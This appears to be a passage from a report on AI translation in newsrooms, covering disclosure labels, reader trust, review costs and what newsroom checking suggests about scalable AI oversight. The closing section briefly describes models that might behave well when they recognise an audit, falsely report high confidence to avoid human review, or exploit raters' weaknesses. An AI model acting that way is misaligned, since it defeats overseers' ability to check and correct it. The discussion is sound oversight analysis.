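The BBC promises to flag every AI translation, although the exemption probably means it doesn't have to, since its journalists approve everything before publication. Seenit's *BBC to launch AI translated Polish-language news service* reports that the BBC promised clear labelling at the launch. Tobitt reports that the Polish site and the BBC's earlier trials in other languages put a line at the bottom of translated articles. The line is probably voluntary, so putting it there is not a legal problem, but many people stop reading before they reach it.

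Newsrooms word their AI disclosures differently. During the trials, BBC News Brasil told readers that its journalists had translated and reviewed the text with the help of AI. The Associated Press (AP) has used a similar line on Spanish stories, crediting an AP editor with the translation and mentioning the help of a generative AI tool. Both lines mention the person before the AI, which suits a process in which someone actually reworks the draft. Readers could not tell from either line whether that person compared the whole article with the English.

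Swissinfo, the international service of Switzerland's public broadcaster, has been more specific. Its credit line on translated news named the original language and DeepL, followed by a set of initials. In an accompanying note, Swissinfo explained that an outside editorial team had written and fact-checked the story. It was also unusually open about its motive, saying that automatic translation gave its own staff more time for in-depth articles. But the fact-checking took place before the translation, so it doesn't ensure that the English matches the German.

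Le Monde in English has told readers that its articles are translated, without disclosing AI. A standard footer identified them as translations of French originals on lemonde.fr and added that the publisher could be liable only for the French version. That disclaimer is awkward under the new rule, because the exemption requires someone to hold ultimate legal responsibility for the published text, which here is the English version. The disclaimer may have little legal force, but it contradicts the assurance that the exemption is supposed to provide.

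The table compares these lines with two simpler notices from earlier in this report. The lines appear as the newsrooms worded them in the years before the EU rule took effect, and newsrooms often revise such wording.

| Notice | AI or automatic translation | Tool | Reviewer | Extent of review | Original article |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BBC News Brasil | Yes | No | "Our journalists" | "Reviewed", with no detail | No |
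| AP in Spanish | Yes | Type only | An AP editor | No | Language only |
| Swissinfo | Yes | DeepL | Initials | No | Language, in the credit line |
| Le Monde in English | No | No | No | No | Yes |
| Le Journal du Net | Yes | No | No | No | No |
| Gizmodo en Español, 2023 | Yes | No | No | No | Mentioned as possibly different |

No notice in the table says whether the reviewer read the source text, although this is what a reader would most need to know to judge the risk that the translation reversed the meaning. A notice could include this in a few more words, such as "translated with AI and checked against the French by a bilingual editor" instead of "translated with AI and edited for style". A newsroom may hesitate to print the first version because it would then have to make sure it was true of every article.

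The name of the tool is less useful to readers. Few know how DeepL compares with ChatGPT, and a name that sounds reassuring or alarming could affect their trust for no good reason. The name would help researchers connect kinds of error with particular systems, but a newsroom could publish it on a separate page.

### How comfortable people are with AI translation

People accept AI translation more readily than most other uses of AI in news. The Reuters Institute's Simon, Nielsen and Fletcher surveyed about 2,000 people in each of six countries for the *Generative AI and News Report 2025*: Argentina, Denmark, France, Japan, the United Kingdom and the United States. On average, 53 per cent were comfortable with journalists using AI to translate, nearly as many as accepted it for correcting spelling and grammar (55 per cent) and far more than accepted an artificial presenter or author (19 per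 cent).

In the same survey, 12 per cent of respondents were comfortable with news made entirely by AI, 21 per cent with news made mostly by AI with some human oversight, 43 per cent with news made mostly by people with some help from AI, and 62 per cent with news made entirely by people. A post-edited translation doesn't fit neatly into any of these categories. A person reported and wrote the story, software produced every sentence of the translation, and another person corrected it. The share of readers comfortable with the same article could be closer to 21 per cent or to 43 per cent, depending on whether the publisher describes it as made mostly by AI or mostly by people.

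Surveys about comfort with translation in general also reveal little about how people would react to a mistake. Respondents may be picturing an error-free holiday phrasebook or foreign film review. They might answer less favourably if the question mentioned a court report and said that a small share of translations reverse a fact.

Only 33 per cent thought that journalists always or often check AI output before publishing it. This gives newsrooms that check every translation a reason to say so. It also suggests that many readers may not assume a person was involved when a label says only "translated with AI".

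In a 2024 survey by Trusting News, an American project that helps newsrooms explain their work, about 94 per cent of more than 6,000 respondents nevertheless wanted journalists to disclose their use of AI. The respondents came from the audiences of participating newsrooms and chose to take part, so they probably care more about journalism than most people do.

### What labels do to trust

Despite that demand for disclosure, experiments suggest that labels can reduce trust. In *"Or They Could Just Not Use It?"*, Toff and Simon showed Americans news articles generated by AI, with or without a label saying so. People trusted the labelled versions less, even though they did not rate them as less accurate or less fair. The drop was concentrated among people who already trusted the news more and knew more about how journalism works, who are the readers a subscription edition most needs to keep.

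Most of the drop disappeared when the articles also listed their sources. This is the most useful result for a translation desk, because a translated article has one obvious source that the publisher can always name.

Altay and Gilardi's *People are skeptical of headlines labeled as AI-generated, even if true or human-made* (2024) reports two experiments with almost 5,000 people in the United States and Britain, some of whom saw headlines labelled as AI-generated. The label lowered people's ratings of the headlines' accuracy and their willingness to share them, whether the headlines were true or false and whether a person or AI had written them. Labelling a headline as false had an effect about three times as large.

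Altay and Gilardi traced the drop to readers' assumption that "AI-generated" meant AI had written the whole article with no human supervision. A label that describes the reviewer's part should therefore cause a smaller drop than one that mentions only AI. This is plausible, but their experiments concerned AI-written news and do not establish it for translations.

Telling readers that AI was involved does not always put them off. In *Willingness to Read AI-Generated News Is Not Driven by Their Perceived Quality*, Gilardi and colleagues (2024) had 599 people in German-speaking Switzerland read articles written by journalists, rewritten by AI or generated by AI. Readers rated all three kinds about equally. When readers of the AI articles were then told of AI's role, they were more willing to continue reading than readers of the journalists' articles, perhaps from curiosity, but they were no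 more willing to read AI-generated news in future. They learned about the AI only after rating the text, so the experiment did not test how a label at the top would have affected their ratings.

None of these experiments used a translated article, and none compared "translated with AI" with "translated with AI and reviewed by a journalist". Labels on translated articles could reduce trust less, since people are more comfortable with AI translation and know that a human reporter wrote the original. They could also reduce it more among readers who have seen bad machine translations. The label's position matters too, because people in an experiment read a short text with the label in view, while a line at the foot of a long article may go almost unseen and have no effect on trust.

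### Whether a lower level of trust is a problem

The better measure of a label is whether it helps readers tell reliable articles from unreliable ones. A fall in trust is not a fault if readers previously trusted the text too much. Suppose readers rate their trust in accurate translations at 70 out of 100 on average, and in inaccurate ones at 66, because they can rarely tell the difference. If a label lowers the scores to 65 and 61, readers have become more cautious, but the gap is still four points, so they are no better at spotting bad translations. A useful label would widen the gap. It is a poor sign that the label Altay and Gilardi tested reduced belief in true headlines as well as false ones.

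None of the newsrooms discussed here has published the error rate of its translations after review, so the label "reviewed by a journalist" describes a procedure without giving readers any idea how many errors remain. Readers who take the phrase as a guarantee could trust a translation more than they should, much as fluent explanations misled participants in Ki and colleagues' experiment.

There is also a commercial objection to labels. If labels reduce trust and the law lets publishers omit them when a human reviews the translation, a publisher that labels anyway may lose readers to one that does the same work without disclosing it. Even if the loss is small, it gives publishers a reason not to disclose.

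Labelling still has benefits that trust scores do not measure. A reader who knows that a quotation is translated will not expect to find those exact words in a speech. The person quoted, or a bilingual reader who notices something odd, has a reason to check the original before blaming the reporter. If a dispatch is marked as a translation from English, an editor at a client newspaper knows that "stinks of despair" may be an idiom translated word for word and can ask the agency about it. Researchers can also count translation errors when corrections identify them as such.

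These benefits come mostly from telling readers that the text is a translation and what language it was translated from. Mentioning AI without this information is less useful, since a human translator can also misread a sentence about bail. Readers may still feel entitled to know about the software, and hiding it could damage their trust more if they find out later.

### Linking to the source text

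A link to the original article would let readers check the translation. Most will never open it, and many could not read it. Xiao and colleagues' museum experiment showed that even people with some knowledge of a language tend to miss changes in meaning. The link would mainly help a small number of fluent readers, but it takes only one of them to report an error. If 10,000 people read an article and one in a thousand compares a doubtful passage with the original, ten people will have partly reviewed the translation at no cost to the newsroom.

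Readers who know only the target language could run the original through another translation tool. Agreement between the two versions would prove little, but a disagreement, such as over who refused bail, would be worth reporting. An email address beside the link would make reporting it easier. Swissinfo's note on translated stories invited feedback this way.

The link should lead to the version the newsroom translated. Reporters update stories, so a French article corrected in the afternoon may no longer match an English translation made that morning. A date and time on both versions would solve most of these mismatches. Where editors have cut the article or added local background, as at BBC News Polska, a short note that they adapted the text would keep readers from mistaking deliberate changes for errors.

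Some publishers will find it harder to link to the original. An agency's English dispatch may have no permanent public page, and a paywall can block a reader who wants to check one sentence. Le Monde could let subscribers to its English edition open the French original of any article. An agency could at least give the source text to its clients' editors, who can fix errors before publication.

Toff and Simon's result on source lists suggests that a link to the original article might also soften the effect of an AI label. But their lists named the material behind an AI-written story, and a link to a single article in a language the reader may not know could work differently. Publishers could test this by adding the link to a random half of their translations. They could count how many readers open it, then compare how many readers of each half report errors and how many of those reports are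 correct. The error reports would be more useful than another survey of trust because they would help the newsroom find mistakes that its reviewers had missed.

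## What newsroom review suggests about overseeing AI at scale

When a newsroom translates more than its editors can compare with the originals, it has to decide how to use their attention. AI developers face a similar decision with far more output, much of it harder to judge than a news translation. In both settings, a second check helps less than expected if it misses the same errors as the first. Each error also takes longer to find as the system improves.

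### A worked example

In an example with invented numbers, a newsroom machine-translates 100 articles, and 20 of the drafts contain one serious error each. A reviewer who catches 70 per cent of these errors corrects 14 and leaves six.

A second reviewer who catches 70 per cent of those six errors leaves 1.8 on average. This assumes the second reviewer is independent, meaning just as likely to catch an error the first missed as any other. If the second reviewer catches only 20 per cent of the six, 4.8 remain on average.

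Now suppose the newsroom switches to a better translation system, which makes a serious error in only two articles out of 100. The reviewer's catch rate falls to 40 per cent because errors are so rare. Only 1.2 errors per 100 articles remain, but the reviewer now reads 125 articles for every error caught, compared with about seven before.

| Check | Errors before | Errors caught | Errors left | Articles read per error caught |
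|---|---|---|---|---|
| First reviewer | 20 | 14 | 6 | 7 |
| Second reviewer, independent | 6 | 4.2 | 1.8 | 24 |
| Second reviewer, similar blind spots | 6 | 1.2 | 4.8 | 83 |
| Better system, one reviewer | 2 | 0.8 | 1.2 | 125 |

Two reviewers can miss the same errors even if both are careful and neither sees the other's work. Suppose 200 of the original articles contain 40 errors, of which 25 are obvious and 15 read as smoothly as correct text, and every reviewer catches all the obvious ones but only a fifth of the smooth ones. Each reviewer then catches 28 of the 40, or 70 per cent. But the 12 errors the first reviewer misses are all smooth ones, so the second finds only a fifth of them. A second human pass like Le Monde's should therefore help most when the two people check in different ways, for instance if one compares the translation with the source text and the other reads only the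 translation.

The fall in the catch rate from 70 to 40 per cent is also an assumption. Research on rare targets makes some fall plausible, but nobody has measured it on a translation desk. In this example, the better system lets fewer errors through however far the catch rate falls, because even with no review it would leave two errors instead of six. The gain disappears if the newsroom uses the new system to publish five times as many translations, because at a 40 per cent catch rate six serious errors would reach readers again.

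If each review takes half an hour, catching one error takes about three and a half hours with the old system and more than 62 with the new one. A manager who sees only how few corrections the reviewer makes may decide to drop the review, which would raise published errors from 1.2 to 2 per 100 articles. Whether preventing one error is worth 62 hours of review depends on how serious the error is, which can range from a wrong film title to a false statement about a suspect.

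### What checking costs in three Norwegian newsrooms

In *I have a front-row seat to Norway’s cutting-edge AI newsroom experiment*, Trattner (2026) asked three Norwegian news organisations what their human checks cost. None had measured it, so most of the answers are estimates. The answers concern headlines and summaries, not translations.

At VG, Norway's largest newspaper, an AI model suggests a headline, search terms and other details for each of about 200 new articles a day. A second model checks the suggestions, then a journalist checks those that pass, and in some newsrooms an editor does too. In October 2026, the second model rejected about one in six of the first model's attempts across all the newsrooms that use the system.

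This order saves people's time because the software check takes the fewest resources. But the second model's rejection rate doesn't measure how well it catches faulty suggestions. To judge that, VG would need to know how many of the rejected suggestions were faulty and how many faulty ones got through.

Bergens Tidende, a regional daily, uses AI to write short versions of the 15 to 20 stories its reporters publish each day. The reporter checks the short version, and then an editor does. The paper's development editor estimated that the reporter's check takes a few seconds to a couple of minutes, and the editor's another minute or two. Writing the short version by hand takes a reporter three to five minutes. The two checks together can take as long as writing, but an editor would probably read a handwritten summary too, so the reporter does seem to save time.

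The same editor guesses that about one summary in ten needs a fix. That would be one or two a day, often enough to remind staff that the software makes mistakes. The usual faults are clumsy grammar or a missing main point. As far as the newspaper knows, it has never published a critical mistake this way, though it may not know about every mistake, since readers of a summary have little reason to report a missing detail.

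Trattner, a professor at the University of Bergen, disclosed that Bergens Tidende and Schibsted Media, which owns VG, help fund the research centre he directs. He was also preparing a grant application with the third newsroom, the local paper Fjell-Ljom. The estimates come from people who work with these systems and may want them to look efficient. But Schibsted's Johanna Johansson also told Trattner that hallucinations in AI-generated content are "surprisingly common".

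### When the reviewer did not write the original

Trattner says the checks are quick because the reporter who wrote the story already knows what the summary should contain. He contrasts this with surveys of office workers, who often have to check work on subjects they do not know. In one survey, by the software company Workday, employees reported that rework took up nearly 40 per cent of the time AI saved them. In another, respondents reported spending nearly two hours dealing with a piece of AI-generated work that looked finished but wasn't.

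A translation reviewer is somewhere between the Bergen reporter and these office workers. The source text contains the right answer, but the reviewer has to read that text to find it. The Bergen reporter knows the story and can read the summary. With a translation, the person who knows the story is often not the one who can read the translated version. The Canadian Press reporter who covered Lich's arrest knew who had denied bail but may not have read French, while the French-speaking editor had to get the answer from the English.

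A newsroom can combine the editor's knowledge of the target language with the reporter's knowledge of the story by letting the editor ask the reporter about doubtful passages, or by showing the reporter a back-translation. Both methods depend on someone having a doubt or taking the time to look. Even reporters who wrote the original can miss errors, as Sacramento Bee reporters did when they overlooked a mix-up in an AI version of their own story.

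Checking a translation will also take much longer than checking a summary, because the reviewer has to read a whole article in two languages. Checking a machine translation can still save time, since translating an article takes much longer than writing a few sentences. The ratio of checking time to writing time in Bergen therefore doesn't predict the ratio for translation.

Editors at Fjell-Ljom tested AI on hundreds of stories, and their main lesson was that a good model is not enough (Vold, 2026, *Redaksjonen må eie arbeidsflyten, ikke bare testen*). They argue that the newsroom also has to control the workflow. For translation, that includes deciding who checks each text and what they compare it with.

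### Supervising AI with the help of AI

Research on scalable oversight deals mostly with difficult output rather than large volumes of it. Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025), in *Human-AI Complementarity*, use the term "amplified oversight" to distinguish the two problems. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) found no literature on extending human oversight to large volumes of AI output. According to *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026), studies of human oversight are mostly conceptual or use artificial checking tasks. A translation desk could therefore be a useful place to study oversight, because people there check real output every day.

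The experiments on difficult output still matter to newsrooms, because they test whether an unreliable AI assistant makes a person's judgement better or worse.

In *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models*, Bowman, Hyun and colleagues (2022) had non-experts answer multiple-choice questions with and without a chatbot that often made mistakes. Some questions came from specialist exams. Others were about stories of roughly 5,000 words, and participants had only five minutes for each question.

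| Task | Person alone | AI alone, best method | Person with AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Specialist exam questions | 57% | 66% | 75% |
| Questions about long stories | 49% | 67% | 77% |

People using the chatbot did better than people or the chatbot alone. But the results cover only four people per task, after the researchers excluded one person per group who had beaten the AI unaided. Participants also saw the correct answer after each question, which nobody can provide when the supervisor really doesn't know. They sometimes believed false claims, too. The group's combined answers to exam questions were right only 81 per cent of the time when they had the highest possible confidence, 99 per cent.

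The story task resembles a translation desk on deadline because the reviewer has a text that settles the question but no time to read all of it closely. One strategy that worked was to ask the chatbot for a quotation supporting its answer, then find the quotation in the story. An editor could similarly ask for the source sentence behind each name, number and attribution in a translation. That would help with the sentence about Lich but not with an omission, because nothing in the translation would prompt the editor to ask about the missing text.

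In *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024) tested AI "critics" that comment on faulty code. Contractors for OpenAI hid bugs in code written by ChatGPT and described each one, so the researchers knew what a reviewer should find. The critics caught substantially more of these bugs than contractors with a median of five years' programming experience, who typically spent about 50 minutes on each piece of code. The critics also invented bugs and raised trivial complaints much more often than people did.

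Contractors who started from the critic's comments caught about as many bugs as the critic alone, with fewer false alarms. They often deleted comments but less often added any, so the final list of problems depended heavily on what the critic had flagged. Translators similarly tended to mark few errors beyond those an AI had already marked.

### Help that makes people agree with the AI

Both of those experiments used models that are now far out of date. *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (Shi, Christ and colleagues, October 2026) reports a much larger test, with 416 people and 3,957 items. The tasks included checking facts, spotting lies by AI systems and judging whether an AI agent's plan was safe.

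Without help, groups of three people were right 62.5 per cent of the time and Anthropic's Sonnet model 65.3 per cent. The groups were right and Sonnet wrong on 12.7 per cent of items, so someone who always knew which of the two answers to pick would have scored 78 per cent.

Shi and colleagues then tried two kinds of assistance. One showed people three possible answers from Sonnet, each with a short reason. The other used Google's Gemini to break a task into smaller questions and fill in the answers it was confident about. Overall accuracy barely changed, but people corrected far fewer of the AI's mistakes.

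| Items the AI got wrong | People right without help | People right with help |
|---|---|---|
| Sonnet, three possible answers | 36.7% | 20.6% |
| Gemini, smaller questions | 36.2% | 21.8% |

With help, people did better on items the AI got right, which hid the loss. Shi and colleagues caution that they compared separate conditions and did not establish that the assistance caused the change. But the pattern fits Jain and colleagues' earlier experiments at Google DeepMind, in which people checked facts in sentences written by Gemini. Showing people the AI's verdict with its reasons or confidence led them to accept its mistakes. Showing them only the search results and quotations it had found improved their accuracy without making them rely on it too much.

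As participants gained practice, individuals working without help improved from 75.1 to 82.7 per cent, and the evidence no longer made a significant difference. Showing the full output, with verdict and confidence, now made participants perform worse. A newsroom that tests a checking tool on new staff could therefore get a result that no longer holds a few months later.

These results suggest that translation tools should show the relevant source sentence beside the translated one rather than label the translation correct or incorrect, so that editors have to judge the meaning themselves. This is an inference from results on fact-checking, and the approach works only for editors who read the source language well.

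### Models that make the same mistakes

A newsroom that cannot afford a second bilingual editor may use a second AI model instead, as VG does for headlines. The gain depends on whether the two models make different mistakes. One way to measure this starts from how often two models are both right or both wrong:

κ = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

Two models that are each right 90 per cent of the time would, by chance, both be right or both be wrong on 82 per cent of questions (0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1). If they actually agree in this way on 91 per cent, κ is (0.91 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82), or 0.5. A κ of 0 means their errors are unrelated, and 1 means they err on the same questions.

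Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, refined this measure to account for which wrong answers models choose and how much probability they give each one. Across 130 models, mistakes were more similar among the more capable ones. AI judges also gave higher marks to models that resembled them, even after the researchers controlled for differences in accuracy.

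*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) found a similar trend, including among models from different companies. In one set of 71 models, when two models both got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60 per cent of the time, compared with 33 per cent if they had guessed.

Adding many more models does not necessarily solve the problem. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) found that a majority vote of 15 models was right 84.3 per cent of the time, while the best single model scored 90.5 per cent. At least one model had the right answer to 98.4 per cent of the questions, but majority voting did not always select it.

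All three studies used multiple-choice questions, where a tempting wrong option can attract several models. A translation can go wrong in many more ways, so two models may be less likely to produce the same error. But some sentences have one tempting misreading, such as taking "denied bail" to describe something Lich did. A second model is probably good at noticing a missing paragraph but less reliable at catching a misreading like that.

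People's errors seem to differ from a model's more than another model's errors do. In the study by Shi and colleagues, the correlation between human and model errors was 0.41, compared with 0.60 between Sonnet's and Gemini's. This is a reason to keep a person in the process even when a second model is more accurate than the person. The advantage shrinks if the person sees the model's verdict first.

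### Auditing a random sample

In a sampling audit, a bilingual assessor compares a random selection of published translations with their source texts. The audit's main purpose is to measure how many errors the normal review misses, which a newsroom cannot learn from complaints.

McAleese and colleagues' study shows why a first reviewer's approval is not enough. When a second contractor, working without help, re-rated answers from ChatGPT's training data that a first contractor had rated "flawless", 6 per cent had a problem serious enough to lower the rating substantially. Some of these lower ratings may reflect differences in taste.

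A small audit can easily miss serious errors when they are rare. If 1.2 per cent of published articles contain a serious error, as with the better system in the worked example, an audit of 100 articles has a 30 per cent chance of finding none. To be 95 per cent confident that the true rate is below 1 per cent, a newsroom needs to audit about 300 articles and find no serious errors. At half an hour each, that takes 150 hours, but spread over a year it comes to about six articles a week.

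The assessor can miss errors too. An assessor who catches 70 per cent of errors would report an error rate well below the true one, and would catch even fewer with the same deadline and habits as the original reviewer. Assessors should have more time than the reviewer and always work from the source text.

Audits also reveal patterns that no single article shows, such as the bias towards male pronouns that the BBC's James Fletcher described. The Reuters Institute reports that Factchequeado, a fact-checking organisation for Spanish speakers in the United States, already evaluates its chatbot every two weeks, in addition to automated tests that it negotiated with the supplier. But *Methods for Evaluating AI Tools in Journalism* (Dungee, 2026) found that researchers have paid little attention to how newsrooms evaluate AI tools. The CNTI briefing also calls for research on how well human review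 and correction work.

### Planting test errors

A newsroom can measure what share of errors a reviewer catches by planting errors in drafts, because it knows how many it planted. An audit counts the errors that reach readers. A newsroom could also try to estimate the reviewer's share by having two editors check the same drafts separately, then using the overlap in what they find to estimate the total number of errors. Ecologists estimate fish populations in a similar way. But the estimated total is too low when the editors tend to miss the same errors. In the example with 40 errors, each editor finds 28, and on average they have about 25.6 in common. The standard formula gives 28 × 28 / 25.6, or about 31 errors, which is about nine too few.

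AI researchers also use planted errors to test automated reviewers. For *AI-Assisted Peer Review at Scale* (2026), researchers inserted errors into published scientific papers to see which ones AI systems would catch. The reviewing system that a major AI conference had tried caught more of the errors than an ordinary language model.

Planted errors are hard to make realistic. McAleese and colleagues found that the bugs their contractors inserted were more severe on average, and harder to find, than the AI's own bugs that reviewers had already reported. Part of the difference arises because people can report only the bugs they notice. The catch rate for planted errors can therefore underestimate or overestimate the rate for natural ones.

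Newsrooms that save their machine drafts have a good source of realistic test errors. They could take a mistake that an editor once corrected, such as the one about Lich, and insert it into a similar draft. These would be errors the software had actually made, but only ones that someone had caught.

Even a fairly large test measures the catch rate imprecisely. If reviewers catch 20 of 50 planted errors, their true rate could be anywhere from about 28 to 54 per cent. That is precise enough to show a fall from 70 per cent, but not to compare two editors with similar records.

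### Sending the riskiest articles to people

Risk-based routing means giving close human review only to the output most likely to be wrong, or most likely to do harm if it is. In the worked example, suppose software selects 25 of the better system's 100 articles, and these contain 60 per cent of the serious errors. If bilingual editors check those 25 closely against the originals and catch 70 per cent of the errors in them, they find 0.84 errors on average, slightly more than the tired reviewer who read all 100, while reading a quarter as many articles. If the selection contains only 40 per cent of the errors, they find 0.56, fewer than the tired reviewer.

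Jain and colleagues made an AI fact-checker's results more accurate by sending the sentences it was least confident about to people. The AI judged each sentence up to 50 times, and its confidence was the share of valid attempts that gave the most common verdict. People checked the 280 sentences with the lowest confidence, out of 1,918. This raised overall accuracy from 87.7 per cent to 89.3, and to 91.3 when people also saw the evidence the AI had found. The researchers chose the confidence cut-off on the same data, so the gain might be a little smaller on new sentences.

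In the same figures, the AI made about 236 mistakes, but only about 111 were in the sentences that went to people. The other 125 or so were in sentences where the AI was confident, so nobody checked them. They made up about three-quarters of the errors that remained after review.

Shi and colleagues had less success. They tried 260 set-ups for choosing between a human and an AI answer. Even with the best rule for each, accuracy was on average 0.3 percentage points lower than using the better source alone. The AI's confidence was often a poor guide to whether it was right, which may explain much of the difference between the two studies.

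The best evidence that software can direct attention to hidden problems comes from McAleese and colleagues. When the software had found fault with an answer rated "flawless", reviewers who saw the critique agreed in 24 per cent of cases that the answer had a serious problem, four times the rate for a second review without a critique. Some reviewers may have accepted criticisms they would not have thought of or agreed with on their own, so the software's real advantage could be smaller.

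How well a system's errors can be singled out also affects the cost of running it. *READY or Not* (2026) treats human review as an expense and measures it along with a system's accuracy. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) reports that two AI systems in those tests differed in accuracy by only 0.3 percentage points, but people had to review 39.2 per cent of one system's work and 29.6 per cent of the other's to reach the same level of reliability. A newsroom choosing between two translation systems with similar scores could therefore save a good deal of work by also testing how well it can predict each system's errors.

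Translation errors are hard to predict. The quality estimation software that doctors used, for example, rated some dangerous translations as fully consistent with the English. A newsroom can rely less on such predictions by deciding which text to check closely based on the harm an error could cause. It could require a full comparison with the original for every court report and every quotation from a named person, whatever the software predicts. It would still need to audit a random sample of the remaining articles, because errors in text that nobody reads closely would otherwise go unnoticed.

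Routing also fails if the reviewer who receives the output cannot check it. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* describes a study of 36 people supervising an AI coding agent. They felt confident but missed defects that produced no visible failure, because they ran general checks instead of looking for evidence of specific faults. An editor who reads a flagged translation for style, without opening the source text, would make the same mistake.

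### Where the comparison fails

News translation is an unusually easy case of AI oversight because the source text contains almost everything a reviewer needs to judge the translation's accuracy. Someone supervising an AI system that designs an experiment or writes a new program has no finished original to compare the work with. They may have to run tests, ask for evidence or break the work into parts small enough to judge, and each of these methods can miss something.

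Bilingual experts can also settle most disputes about a translation. Bowman and colleagues relied on a similar advantage when they proposed testing oversight on tasks where experts know the right answer but the people supervising the AI do not. The experts then judge the result at the end. The method is meant to prepare for AI systems that know more than any available expert. Nobody could directly count the errors of such a system, so a low number of reported errors would be even harder to interpret.

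The largest difference is that translation systems do not try to deceive the reviewer. Their errors may be hard to see but do not depend on who is checking, so a random sample of last month's translations is a fair guide to this month's if the software, the instructions and the mix of stories stay the same. Bowman and colleagues also want oversight to work on models that deliberately mislead people. Such a model might behave well whenever it recognised an audit, or make errors unlike those the testers had planted. Using the model's own confidence to decide which outputs go to human reviewers would be unsafe, because the model could falsely report high confidence.

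A milder version of the problem could arise without any intent to deceive. McAleese and colleagues warn that training an AI system on human ratings can reward it for exploiting the raters' weaknesses. If a newsroom trained its translation system on texts its editors had approved, every error they had missed would count as a correct translation. The system could learn to make fewer of the errors editors notice while still making the ones they miss. Adding translations from a careful bilingual audit to the training data would reduce that risk, but only for errors the auditors caught.
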